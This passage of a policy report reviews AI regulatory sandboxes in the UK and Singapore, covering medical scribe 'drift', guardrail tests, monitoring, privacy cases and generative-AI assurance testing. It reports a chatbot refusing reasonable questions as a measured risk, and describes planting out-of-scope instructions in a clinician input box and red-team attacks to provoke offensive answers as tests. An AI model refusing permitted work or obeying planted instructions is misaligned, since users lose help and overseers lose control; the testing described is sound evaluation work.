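- a second language model, GPT-5.2, examined every unsupported passage and judged whether it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other clinical decision
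- a note counted as drifting if it had at least one such passage

One flagged passage recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, which the transcript did not support. A doctor reading it might rule out an asbestos-related lung disease too soon. Another passage recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, but the clinician never gave it.

The company tested two guardrails, which are automatic controls on what the model receives or produces. The Shell compares the draft note with its sources and removes or rewrites anything they do not support. The Context Guardrail screens a text box where clinicians can add information that nobody said aloud. It is meant to catch instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request to recommend a treatment.

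For the virtual test, the company used 100 simulated consultations and planted text in the box each time, including a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. For the real-world test, it ran actual consultations through a parallel copy of the system without storing them, while clinicians kept using the normal product. It tested each consultation with neither guardrail on, with each one alone, and with both. It used 580 real consultations to measure drift and 1,745 to measure precision, the share of passages in a note that the sources support.

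| Shell | Context Guardrail | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift | Precision in real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 56% | 39% | 0.970 |
| Off | On | 42% | 30% | 0.971 |
| On | Off | 13% | 17% | 0.990 |
| On | On | 10% | 20% | 0.989 |

The Shell worked both in the simulation and in real use. With both guardrails on, the share of real notes with drift fell from 39% to 20%, and essentially all of that drop was due to the Shell. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation but had no significant effect in real use, because there was almost nothing for it to catch. Clinicians typed something into the box in only 15% of real consultations, and the company found little sign of attempted misuse. TORTUS AI still considers the guardrail worth having against rare deliberate misuse. The MHRA took the result as a warning that developers may prepare for attacks that seldom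 happen and miss the ordinary variety of clinical work.

The 30% in the table seems to contradict this, since it suggests that the Context Guardrail alone did reduce drift in real notes. But the company's statistical test used the share of drifting passages within each note, which hardly changed (2.9% to 2.8%). The 30% may also be a misprint, since the standard deviation printed next to it, 0.49, would fit a share of about 40%.

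The product's precision of 0.989 is compatible with drift in a fifth of its notes. If 1.1% of passages lack support and a note has 20 passages, about one note in five will contain at least one unsupported passage.

The drift figures cover drafts that clinicians had not yet reviewed, so they don't measure how many errors reached patients' records. They also depend on a language model's verdicts, and the company reports no comparison of these with clinicians' judgements. In the real-world test with both guardrails off, 3.0% of passages lacked support and 2.9% counted as drift. The samples differed, but the model seems to have classed nearly every invention as something that could affect care. In the simulation with both guardrails on, few of the flagged notes involved a diagnosis (0.3% of all notes) or a prescription (1%), while 12% fell under "other". The 39% is therefore better read as the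 share of notes with an invention that might affect care than as the share in which the software acted as a doctor.

TORTUS AI argued that drift moves the product into Class IIa, the next class up. But under the interpretation in the MHRA's case study report, content that the AI invents is a safety problem the maker has to control, while features deliberately designed to guide decisions can change the product's intended purpose and class. Nobody in the project set a drift rate at which a product should move up a class.

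AutoMedica had tried a different way to limit hallucinations, or invented statements, in the pilot. Its SmartGuideline tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a trusted source and a model then answers from them. The source was the clinical guidance of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations on 436 medical questions, while a baseline model produced 23. SmartGuideline also gave very similar answers when testers repeated a question.

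This is good evidence that retrieval helps with questions of this kind. Still, finding no errors in 436 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, which would matter in a product that answers thousands of questions a day. The MHRA recommended that guidance encourage such techniques, along with monitoring after sale to catch rarer errors.

### When a wellbeing coach becomes a medical device

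Numan had the opposite problem to TORTUS AI, because features it deliberately added might change the regulatory status of its product, Nu. Nu chats with people on a medicated weight-loss programme about food, exercise and habits, and Numan regards it as a wellbeing product outside medical device rules. For the workshop, Numan described four versions. The first gave general advice, the second used data such as weight and sleep, the third explained blood tests that a clinician had already reviewed, and the fourth remembered the user's history and followed trends.

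Workshop participants were mostly comfortable with software giving general lifestyle advice, but much less comfortable with it explaining a blood result to a particular person. Telling someone their iron is low might pass as information, but telling them they have iron deficiency is closer to a diagnosis. Suggesting supplements makes either message more medical. Participants did not think a disclaimer would be enough if the product encouraged people to rely on its interpretation.

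The MHRA noticed that participants treated wording and disclaimers as important signals when asked about products in the abstract, but paid more attention to what a product did when they had a concrete one in front of them. The agency also learned that when companies add features one at a time, each addition can look harmless, but together they can turn the product into a medical device.

The evidence for this comes from a discussion. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration of the prototype, and time ran out before participants reached Numan's second question, about a safety filter called Aegis. Participants also did not agree on a precise boundary. The case gives developers a better idea of which features to worry about, but a company with a borderline product would still have to ask the regulator.

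### Planning updates in advance

Makers of medical devices must keep checking how their products perform once they are on the market, which regulators call post-market surveillance. If this reveals a fault in an AI product, the obvious remedy is an update, but a significant change may require a new assessment. A predetermined change control plan is meant to make updates easier. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve. If the assessor approves the plan at the start, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval each time.

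NHS England did the most work on this idea. Its Safe Summarisation tool uses a language model to extract quotations from a patient's hospital notes and writes a structured summary for a clinician to check. The team drew up a plan covering changes to the model, the instructions and the reference material, and tested parts of it on artificial patient notes. A language model scored each summary on qualities such as completeness and readability.

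In the first trial, the team replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the newer Sonnet 4.6. Summaries became more complete and more concise but harder to read. In the examples the team looked at, the newer model tended to pack in more information. In the second trial, telling the model to write as a senior consultant made the summaries more complete, while telling it to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training made them more readable. Adding a sentence or two to the instructions could therefore measurably change the summaries, which is a reason to test changes to instructions about as carefully as a change of model.

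The third trial went less well. To test its monitoring, the team introduced a made-up disease halfway through a four-week set of notes, but the monitoring didn't detect it. The summarising model inferred enough from the surrounding symptoms to write an acceptable summary, and the scoring model had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. Scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context. A hospital that relied on such scores could miss a real change in its patients. NHS England concluded that watching for unusual inputs and collecting quick feedback from users would work better.

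The completeness score also varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times. The team had not calibrated the scoring model, and it turned to another method. In this method, a model answers 49 questions based on clinicians' advice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. NHS England judged its own plan plausible and internally consistent but unproven in live conditions.

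Philips had the same problem in the pilot. It used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports, which could be useful where real ones are scarce or private. Automated and human reviewers showed some promise in judging the reports' quality. But the MHRA pointed out that a language model used to judge another model's output may share its errors and confirm them. The agency called for independent validation standards, and for more research before such data count as evidence for a medical device.

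The company behind Eye2Gene often can't check whether its models' predictions are right. One model predicts from a retinal scan whether a patient has an inherited eye disease, and another predicts which of 63 genes is responsible. Doctors would normally check the second prediction with a genetic test, but these tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of cases. For those patients, the company can't tell whether its model has become less accurate, so surveillance can't reliably trigger an update.

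The company proposed to allow updates as long as the first model's accuracy stayed between 70% and 98%. The model had achieved 93% on an independent test set, so this range would have let its accuracy fall by up to 23 percentage points. Workshop participants considered the plan underdeveloped, particularly on how the company would decide about each change. They were divided on whether the company could list all of the roughly 300 relevant genes in Eye2Gene's intended purpose, label the product for only 63, and then add the others under the plan. They agreed that clinicians should be able to see every update but receive active alerts only for those that matter to their work.

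DeepX Health presented two scenarios about its skin lesion software. In the first, surveillance shows that the product performs worse for some groups, such as people with darker skin, and the company wants to retrain it under an approved plan. There may be too little British data on those groups to do so. Participants thought representative foreign data might help, but were wary of retraining on artificial images. In the second scenario, DeepX would gradually reduce or remove the clinician's confirmation of the AI's output. This could change the risk to patients even if the software stayed the same. Participants resolved neither scenario, and DeepX ran no product tests that might have helped.

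### What counts as the right answer?

Laboratories normally run extra tests to check whether a bowel tumour has a defect in its DNA repair system. PANProfiler, software already on the British market, infers this from an ordinary microscope image. Panakeia tested it on 2,636 images from 791 patients at a hospital in Leeds, and the person running the software did not know the laboratory results.

The software detected 97.9% of cases with the defect and correctly cleared 93.8% of those without it. Because only about 12% of cases had the defect, false alarms still made up about three in ten positive results. Negative results were right 99.7% of the time. The software gave a definite answer in 80% of cases. Panakeia proposed reporting this share as a separate measure, because the remaining patients still need the laboratory test. Workshop participants accepted extra measures as long as companies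 also reported the traditional ones.

These are the strongest diagnostic figures from phase 2, although they come from a single hospital and from the manufacturer. Panakeia also compared two versions of the software. The newer one gave a definite answer in 81% of cases, up from 54%, and was slightly more accurate. Because the software's purpose had not changed, participants thought such an update might not need a full new assessment. However, they warned that many small changes could add up to a different product.

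Octopath, which reads tissue samples, raised a harder problem. Regulators usually judge such software by comparing it with pathologists, which works badly if the software detects features they miss. Octopath's developers at University College London told the workshop that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that a chemical stain for cell division supported many of the extra detections. They proposed ranking such biological evidence, or patients' survival, above agreement among experts. Participants were open to this for high-risk cancer grading. But the MHRA treats the figures as illustrations for discussion, and they don't establish that Octopath outperforms pathologists in practice.

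The developers also hoped to reuse evidence from one type of cancer when extending the software to another. Representatives of Approved Bodies replied that current practice usually requires new clinical evidence for each type of tissue.

OncoFlow and Panakeia both looked at how to explain an AI's output. OncoFlow tried plain-language statements, reasons generated by the model, and calculations of which inputs most influenced a result. Panakeia measured how much tumour each image contained, since a result based on very little tumour is less certain. Both workshops concluded that regulators and clinicians need different explanations, because regulators want to know how the model works in general and clinicians want to know when to doubt a particular result.

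### Human oversight can fade

Many of these products depend on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. But a clinician who has approved hundreds of good notes may read the next one less carefully, and an unusually accurate product could make this worse because people would have fewer reminders that it can fail. The MHRA therefore concluded that manufacturers should monitor whether human oversight stays equally effective over a product's lifetime.

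The best direct evidence comes from the pilot, in which Newton's Tree used its FAMOS dashboard to monitor an AI product at two hospital sites and the project reviewed 180 reports. According to the MHRA, the monitoring revealed a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one site. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and differences in experience contributed. This is a useful warning from clinical work, but one site can't show how common the problem is.

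Phase 2 added less than the MHRA's confident wording might suggest. NHS England planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the test because it lacked time and had no established users to study. In a related project, a dashboard recorded how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it. A fall in editing could mean they had stopped paying attention, or that the summaries had improved. Telling these apart would take a longer study, perhaps one in which researchers plant known errors and record how many the clinicians find.

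Experts in phase 2 also disagreed about how good an AI has to be before people can rely on it. Some wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians answered that nobody could guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. A fair standard would probably compare the AI with current practice and give more weight to dangerous errors than to trivial ones.

### A significant change may not matter, and a small one may

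A change is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one that large, but it may not matter to patients. For example, a hospital's new scanner might shift the statistics of every image without affecting any diagnosis. With enough data, surveillance software can constantly flag tiny differences.

Average scores can also miss serious problems. If a summary changes a "likely" diagnosis to a "confirmed" one, most automatic scores will barely change, but the patient may get the wrong treatment. DeepX's scenario showed how acceptable overall accuracy can hide poor results for one group. A model discussed at the Octopath workshop detected about 91% of what it should, above its 90% threshold, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week.

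The MHRA sensibly recommended that manufacturers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, but the phase 2 tests were far from meeting this standard. NHS England counted errors without grading their severity and did not test for bias. TORTUS AI's measure gives a note the same score whether it contains one minor fabrication or several dangerous ones.

### From recommendations to rules

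The phase 2 report ends with 31 recommendations, of which 13 are for the MHRA itself. The agency should, among other things:

- explain what a change control plan must contain and which changes to an AI product are significant
- update its guidance on intended purpose and on when software is a medical device
- give worked examples of performance measures for AI diagnostic tests
- explain how companies can show that human oversight works
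- consider publishing the intended purpose of each registered device

Most of the others are for manufacturers and Approved Bodies to improve their own testing and monitoring. One is for everyone involved to think about products such as Nu that may fall outside the MHRA's powers but still affect people's health.

As of July 2026, little of this had become guidance. The MHRA had named no finished guidance from the Airlock, though participants told an independent evaluator that guidance was what they most wanted to see. The closest thing to a result from the pilot is a report on artificial data by an expert group that the MHRA convened with the PHG Foundation, a health policy think-tank. The report covers the best practices that the pilot had called for, but it came from a parallel programme, and its principles for developers are not binding.

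The Airlock's findings have also gone to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new regulatory framework. The MHRA says the findings informed the Commission's work but does not say which of the Airlock's recommendations the Commission took up. As of July 2026, the Commission had not delivered its own recommendations, which are due that year and will help set the priorities for phase 3.

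Change control plans have come closest to becoming law. The MHRA had already agreed general principles for them with the American and Canadian regulators, and draft regulations for them appeared while the agency was preparing its phase 2 report. The programme report calls the regulations a draft, while the MHRA's case study report describes the draft as "now in place", so their legal status at that point is unclear. The timing also makes it hard to credit the Airlock with the regulations.

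The provisions apply only to devices that an Approved Body has to assess, so they would not cover TORTUS or Safe Summarisation, which NHS England intends to self-certify as a Class I device. The makers of such products can already update them without outside assessment, so a change control plan would be a form of self-discipline. The greater concern for patients is probably that no Approved Body checks whether these companies monitor their products properly, a problem TORTUS AI raised about its own device class.

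## What have the UK's privacy and financial regulators tested?

The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, mainly gives advice, like its Norwegian counterpart, whereas in the AI Airlock companies ran their products and the MHRA studied the figures. The ICO chose 10 projects from 64 applications for its first round in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric travel and reducing algorithmic bias among projects chosen*. The next round, in 2020, was for projects on children's privacy or data sharing, and the ICO has since turned to emerging technologies. Three AI projects with published exit reports, on face matching, age estimation and credit, were at very different stages when the ICO saw them.

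### Onfido and the faces of other companies' customers

Onfido checks identities for banks and other businesses. A customer sends a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and the software estimates how likely the two faces are to belong to the same person. Onfido suspected that its facial recognition worked less well for some ethnic groups than for others. That matters because a client will probably turn away someone who fails the check. The company joined the sandbox in July 2019 to find out how to measure and reduce this bias without breaking privacy law.

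Measuring bias requires knowing which group each face belongs to. Onfido sorted its images by the country that issued the identity document, so it labelled someone with French papers French or European. This is crude, because a French citizen's family may come from anywhere. Even so, the regulator thought the labels probably revealed ethnic origin, according to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020). That would make them special category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as health data and ethnicity.

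The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use such data to monitor whether they treat groups equally, as long as they don't use it to make decisions about particular individuals, are unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress, and leave out anyone who has objected. NAV faced the same conflict between fairness and privacy in Norway's sandbox and did not resolve it.

The most widely useful answer was about Onfido's legal role when it trains its software on images of its clients' customers, a question missing from the original plan. AI suppliers usually regard themselves as processors, companies that handle data on someone else's instructions. The ICO agreed that Onfido is a processor when it checks an identity for a bank. But when Onfido pools images from several clients to improve its own software, it decides how to use them, so it probably becomes a controller and needs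 its own legal basis.

The ICO thought legitimate interests would probably serve as the lawful basis for training, provided Onfido showed that its interests did not override those of the people in the pictures. Onfido, like Juridisk ABC in Norway, therefore found it easier than NAV to justify training.

The arrangement's main weakness is that the right to object is of little use to customers who have never heard of Onfido, the company training on their faces. Many clients put their own branding on Onfido's software, so customers may never see its name. Onfido's contracts require clients to tell customers about the training, and anyone who wants to object has to go through the client. The ICO called this a substantial effort and identified no further steps, though it promised to develop its thinking on privacy notices in AI supply chains.

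Onfido did all the technical work, and the ICO ran no tests of its own. Onfido measured performance for each group, retrained the software in different ways and measured again, then published a research paper in February 2020. The ICO wrote that Onfido had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly, but its exit report gives no error rates. Onfido said it would keep using the methods whenever it retrained the software. It also planned to replace countries with finer groupings, and would have to check again whether each new set of labels was special category data.

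### Yoti changes the regulator's mind

Yoti's software estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. The company wanted to extend it to children aged 6 to 12, so that games sites and forums meant only for children could check that the people joining were children. It entered the sandbox in November 2020 with two partners. Go Bubble, which makes virtual classroom software, would collect training images, and the British Esports Association would test the age estimation software on a new platform for its members.

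The pandemic prevented both partners from contributing, and the trial never took place. Yoti instead gathered images from parents, who uploaded pictures of their children through a web portal, and from schools in South Africa, where parents signed consent forms. The ICO helped Yoti write consent and privacy notices that children could understand, but it did not advise on the South African collection.

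Partway through, the ICO and Yoti added a question about whether estimating age from a face involves special category data. Under the GDPR, biometric data, such as measurements of a face, belongs in this category only when an organisation uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. Under the ICO's guidance, organisations also had to meet the stricter rules for special category data if they used biometrics to learn something about a person or treat them differently in any way. Yoti's product does both, but it doesn't identify anyone.

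The ICO concluded that its guidance was wrong on this point and rewrote it (*Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*, 2022). Under the new wording, such uses will still probably involve special category data. An organisation that thinks its product is an exception must record its reasons and evidence in its data protection impact assessment, and consult the ICO if a high risk remains.

Few sandbox projects have had as traceable an effect on a regulator as Yoti's, which led to a specific change in guidance that applies to everyone. However, the conclusion rests on Yoti's own description of how its software works. The ICO also assumed, without deciding, that the images counted as biometric data, because the answer would have made little practical difference to Yoti. Companies that estimate other things from faces, such as mood, could try the same argument, so a lot depends on how strictly the ICO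 examines the evidence they record.

The ICO did not check the software's accuracy either. Yoti claimed in October 2021 that its estimates for this age group were accurate to within 1.28 years. The company kept the age group in its product, and its *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) reported a nearly unchanged average error of 1.3 years in July 2025. For girls, the average error ranged from 1.1 years in the lightest of three skin-tone groups to 1.5 in the darkest.

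With errors of this size, the software can't reliably separate a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. For a children's forum, it matters more how often the software mistakes an adult for a child. Yoti's average error of 2.7 years for people aged 25 to 70 suggests that this is rare for most adults, but the average could still include a few very large errors. The cancelled trial would have been a chance to look for them.

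### Good With and an app that did not exist yet

Good With, a start-up, wanted to help people aged 18 to 24 who struggle to borrow because they have little credit history. It planned an app that would give each user a "financial readiness score", which lenders could consider alongside an ordinary credit score. The app would calculate the score from conversations with a chatbot, psychometric tests of traits such as impulsivity, and the user's bank transactions, which would count the most.

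The ICO worked with Good With from August 2021 to November 2022, with a two-month break. Much of its advice concerned data that the company had misjudged or not yet thought about:

- Training data may still be personal data after the company removes names, particularly if each person keeps a unique identifier.
- A psychometric test that suggests stress or anxiety may produce health data.
- An address or occupation can act as a proxy for gender or health, so a model may discriminate without ever using those characteristics.
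- Letting users switch features on and off does not mean that consent is the right legal basis for everything the features do.

Users of the chatbot might type in sensitive information that Good With did not want, so the company planned to erase it automatically. But the app would have to store the information briefly first, which counts as processing and needs a justification. The ICO's provisional view was that Good With might have to ask users for explicit consent to the deletion.

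The project led Good With to drop its plan for users to speak to the chatbot. It switched to text after discussing with the ICO how intrusive voice recordings could be. Such a change is easier and much cheaper to make before the product is finished.

The early stage also limited what the ICO could conclude. The ICO says in its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) that it reviewed only unfinished designs and that Good With had more work to do before it could comply with the law. For instance, it was hard to settle which of the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions would apply, because this depended on how lenders would use the score. The ICO recommended testing whether the score sorted people correctly at the thresholds for getting a loan. Good With promised to do so once it had launched an early version, and to continue its compliance work. The published account ends before anyone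 could know whether the score predicts who will repay a loan.

### Later projects at the ICO

Newer participants have brought AI into more sensitive settings. The ICO lists two AI projects that ended in November 2025. Eclipse Digital Solutions and Geutebruck were developing a system that uses sensors in bedrooms and common areas to predict and prevent falls among people in social care. West Yorkshire Police wanted a tool that would help officers assess risk after a domestic abuse incident by predicting whether a serious offence would follow within 12 months. A wrong prediction could leave a victim without protection or bring unjustified police attention to a family, so the tool's error rates matter at least as much as its legal basis.

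The Cancer Awareness Trust worked with the ICO on generative AI for health, including an ethical framework and ways to anonymise data for research. The trust went into liquidation before the exit report came out, so the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) concentrates on lessons for other organisations. Publishing the report was useful because the advice would otherwise have been lost when the trust closed.

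The ICO has secured government funding to improve the sandbox and research its economic impact, according to WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

### The FCA's two AI programmes

The FCA, which opened the first fintech sandbox, now runs two AI programmes for different stages of development. Its Supercharged Sandbox, launched in 2025 with the chip company Nvidia, is for firms that are still experimenting. It gives them computing power, data and software tools to test whether an idea works before customers use it. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in real markets. The FCA and the AI testing company Advai help them work out how to assess the risks and monitor the system once customers are using it.

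Live Testing is the better stage for finding out how an AI product behaves in practice, because real use can differ from a simulation, as TORTUS AI found. A bank's customers, for example, will ask its chatbot questions that nobody put in the test data. The Supercharged Sandbox is better for discarding bad ideas cheaply.

The FCA announced the first Live Testing cohort in December 2025. It included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the uses ranged from handling complaints to helping customers decide how to spend and save. Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* reports that eight firms joined the second cohort. These firms began testing in April 2026 and were due to finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation report to follow. Financial IT's *FCA Announces Second Cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026) adds that the FCA planned to publish examples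 of good and poor practice later in 2026.

These announcements describe participants and plans but give no results. Their one figure is a 49% rise in applications to the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, its more general services for innovative firms. The rise shows that firms want the FCA's help, but not whether the AI they test treats customers well. A useful evaluation would report how often the systems gave customers wrong or harmful answers, and how many firms changed or abandoned a product as a result.

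### When a product falls under several regulators

Good With's app shows the limits of a sandbox run by one regulator. A chatbot that advises young people on whether to save or borrow may fall under financial services law, which the ICO doesn't enforce, so the company could follow all of the ICO's advice and still break the FCA's rules.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened the AI and Digital Hub as a one-year pilot in April 2024 to try to deal with such cases. The forum brings together the ICO, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. A company could send in a question that concerned at least two of these regulators and get a single, free informal answer. The regulators published some answers as case studies so that other companies could use them.

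The Hub was more like a help desk than a sandbox. It could spare a company from reconciling separate replies from several regulators, but the regulators did not run the product or work with the company for months, as the ICO did with Onfido. They also had to answer under existing law, so the Hub could not help a company whose problem was the law itself.

### The AI Growth Lab would relax the rules

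The government proposed a more radical programme in October 2025 in *AI Growth Lab*, a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The programme would let approved companies use AI products in live markets while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular legal requirements. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* lists planning, clinical care and robotics as the department's main examples.

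The government's guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, describes how this would work for sandboxes across the economy, including the AI Growth Lab. Officials would identify a law that hinders a new product, and the government would then legislate to create a sandbox for it. Companies could apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and test the product under supervision. If the evidence showed the legal change was safe and effective, ministers could lay legislation to make it permanent.

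The Growth Lab would connect the experiment to the legislation from the start, so it addresses a different problem from the ICO's sandbox. Onfido and Yoti needed to know what the law meant, and a regulator could tell them. NAV, however, needed clearer legislation, which its sandbox could not deliver.

None of this can happen under current law. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) reports that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who supports the Lab, pointed out in March 2026 that it would need primary legislation. The King's Speech in May announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to provide the powers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, promised on 7 September that the powers would be ready to use in 2027. In late 2026 the power to relax rules was still only planned, and no company had tested an AI product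 under it.

A version without the new powers, the advisory AI Growth Lab, has already opened. It started with legal services, where the government saw strong demand from industry. The Legal Services Board, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers and the ICO provide the advice, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the first cohort was to have around 10 to 12 participants, each with up to nine months of support, and that applications closed on 27 September.

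Participants get no funding, no approval of their product and no protection from enforcement. *AI Growth Lab*, the government's listing for applicants, even rules out letters of comfort, in which a regulator says how it expects to treat a company. The advisory Lab therefore has little in common with the original proposal besides its name, and resembles the Hub with a longer period of support.

### Arguments over the Growth Lab

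The call for evidence closed in January 2026. The government had said it would publish a summary of the responses, but when an MP asked in May whether it planned to publish its own response, the minister did not commit to one, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several organisations have published their own submissions or comments.

Supporters argue that some rules block useful products before anyone can gather evidence about them. The government's guidance mentions high costs and long approval times before testing can begin, and requirements that differ between regulators. techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomed the Lab as a way to help companies develop and deploy AI safely in key sectors. The IET, a professional body for engineers, supported the overall proposal. A trial under relaxed rules could also reduce guesswork in debates over regulation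 by showing ministers what happens when a requirement is lifted.

The Royal Statistical Society accepted that the Lab could help but doubted that it was aimed at the main problem. In *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the society's AI task force argues that the biggest barriers to adopting AI are a lack of skills, data that is not ready to use, and the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. If so, lifting a rule will do little for a hospital or council with disorganised records. The objection is weaker for robotics and other products that companies have already built but that a specific law keeps off the market.

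Others worry about which rules the Lab might relax. Responsible AI UK (2026), a network of researchers, welcomed spaces for innovation as long as they had appropriate guardrails. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the Lab could never modify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Lab would have safeguards, as Parallel Parliament (2026) records. The July guidance includes time limits and the ability to stop a test, but it doesn't list any laws that the Lab couldn't modify. According to Pinsent Masons, the bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. This could make it harder for a regulator to insist on a cautious reading of those safeguards.

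Turning a successful trial into permanent law poses another difficulty. The companies in a trial will have applied, passed a selection process and worked under close supervision, but a permanent change would also apply to companies that are less careful and less closely supervised. Ministers could reduce this risk by keeping some of the trial's conditions, such as monitoring and incident reporting.

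Critics also question whether the Lab can substitute for general AI legislation. The Institute for the Future of Work notes in its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) that the government has postponed a standalone AI bill indefinitely, which makes the design of the Lab more important. Lord Holmes wants a single bill covering AI in all sectors, because he thinks legislating piece by piece will leave the law less clear and consistent. A general law could set minimum protections while the Lab tests exceptions to more specific rules. Without such a law, Parliament would have to set those protections in the Regulating for Growth Bill or separately for each sandbox.

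## What did Singapore find by testing generative AI applications?

Companies often don't know how to test the products they build on language models. Singapore's main AI sandbox deals with this problem and leaves the rules alone, unlike Britain's Growth Lab, which would change rules that stand in a product's way.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, runs the sandbox with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They introduce a company that has built or deployed a generative AI application, which the programme calls a deployer, to a specialist testing firm. The two companies negotiate terms and have up to three months to test the application and write a case study. The testing firm always runs the tests. IMDA doesn't charge for its guidance and introductions, but the testing firm may charge for its work.

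The sandbox does not give participants regulatory approval from IMDA or any other regulator, according to the AI Verify Foundation's website. Other Singaporean regulators may take part, at least as observers, but participants can exclude them, according to IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). In Norway's sandbox, by contrast, access to the regulator was the main benefit for participants.

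### From a catalogue of tests to a standing sandbox

IMDA and the foundation opened their first sandbox for generative AI, the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, in October 2023. It centred on a shared catalogue of methods for evaluating large language models. Model developers such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic joined the sandbox.

The next programme, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, tested products built on AI models rather than the models themselves. It recruited participants in February 2025, ran tests in March and April and published its findings on 29 May. It matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, France and Taiwan.

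The pilot accepted only applications that were in use or about to be, and required an outside firm to test them. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), nine of the 17 applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for the deployer's own staff or a client's staff. A person was involved in the immediate workflow of 12 applications.

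On 7 July 2025 the pilot became the standing Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which takes applications at any time and also covers newer risks, as Siew (2025) reports in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*. Applications must add to what IMDA and the foundation already know, for example by covering a type of product or risk that the pilot did not. Another customer service chatbot might therefore be turned away even if its maker badly needed help. Current participant totals are harder to establish, so the pilot's 17 deployers and 16 testers remain the best figures for the programme's size.

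### Choosing what to test

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results, while running the tests and computing numbers was easy. The testers had to decide which risks mattered and choose the inputs, a measure of performance and a way to score the answers.

Some pairs started with a long list of known AI risks and rated each one for the product in question. Others asked what the deployer and the people affected were most worried about. The first method is easier to defend to a regulator, while the second is faster but may need justifying afterwards. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised for 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of existing rules in the deployer's industry and harmful content were each a concern for nine, unfair bias for five, and security for three.

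The risks led to quite different measures.

| Application | Testing firm | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's visitor chatbot | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Refusing reasonable questions | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
| MIND Interview's hiring tool | Fairly | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare how often different groups succeed, by sex, race and both together |
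| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | PwC | Inaccurate or inconsistent drafts | Rate of invented or contradictory statements, and similarity of drafts made from the same input |
| Synapxe's public health chatbot | AIDX | Advice that could harm someone's wellbeing | Points for how well the chatbot blocked requests outside its policy |

Many testing tools score "faithfulness", meaning how well an answer keeps to its source documents, but they define it differently. One version checks that the documents support every statement, while another checks only that they don't contradict any. If a chatbot adds a plausible fee that its documents never mention, it fails the first version and passes the second. The foundation advises deployers to have a subject expert approve the exact definition.

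Getting suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions with marking criteria, worked for general risks such as toxic language but could not show whether a bot answered correctly from a company's private manuals. Testers used benchmarks in only five cases and mostly made their own material. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications and assembled product-specific data for nine. They also used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave, in seven cases.

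At Changi Airport, for example, Guardrails AI invented types of traveller with help from airport staff, then had a language model write many questions for each type. For Fourtitude, which makes a chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, AIDX wrote attacks to draw out answers that would offend Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. A benchmark written for American users would probably have missed many such answers.

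Choosing and designing the tests left testers with limited time to run them. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but PRISM Eval and Verify AI used tens of thousands or more. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### Language models as judges

A few lines of code can check whether a date is right, but judging whether a summary is complete or a reply is tactful takes some understanding. People can do this well for a few dozen answers but not for thousands, so most testers used a second language model, known as an LLM judge. It receives the question, the application's answer, the marking criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score.

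The main report's text gives 14 applications with an LLM judge and 13 with human review, but its table reverses the figures. Many applications used both methods, because testers used people to check the judge. In this process, called calibration, experts mark a sample of answers, and the testers compare those marks with the judge's and rewrite the judge's instructions where the two differ. Verify AI, which tested a chatbot about road safety, also used statistical models to check its judge.

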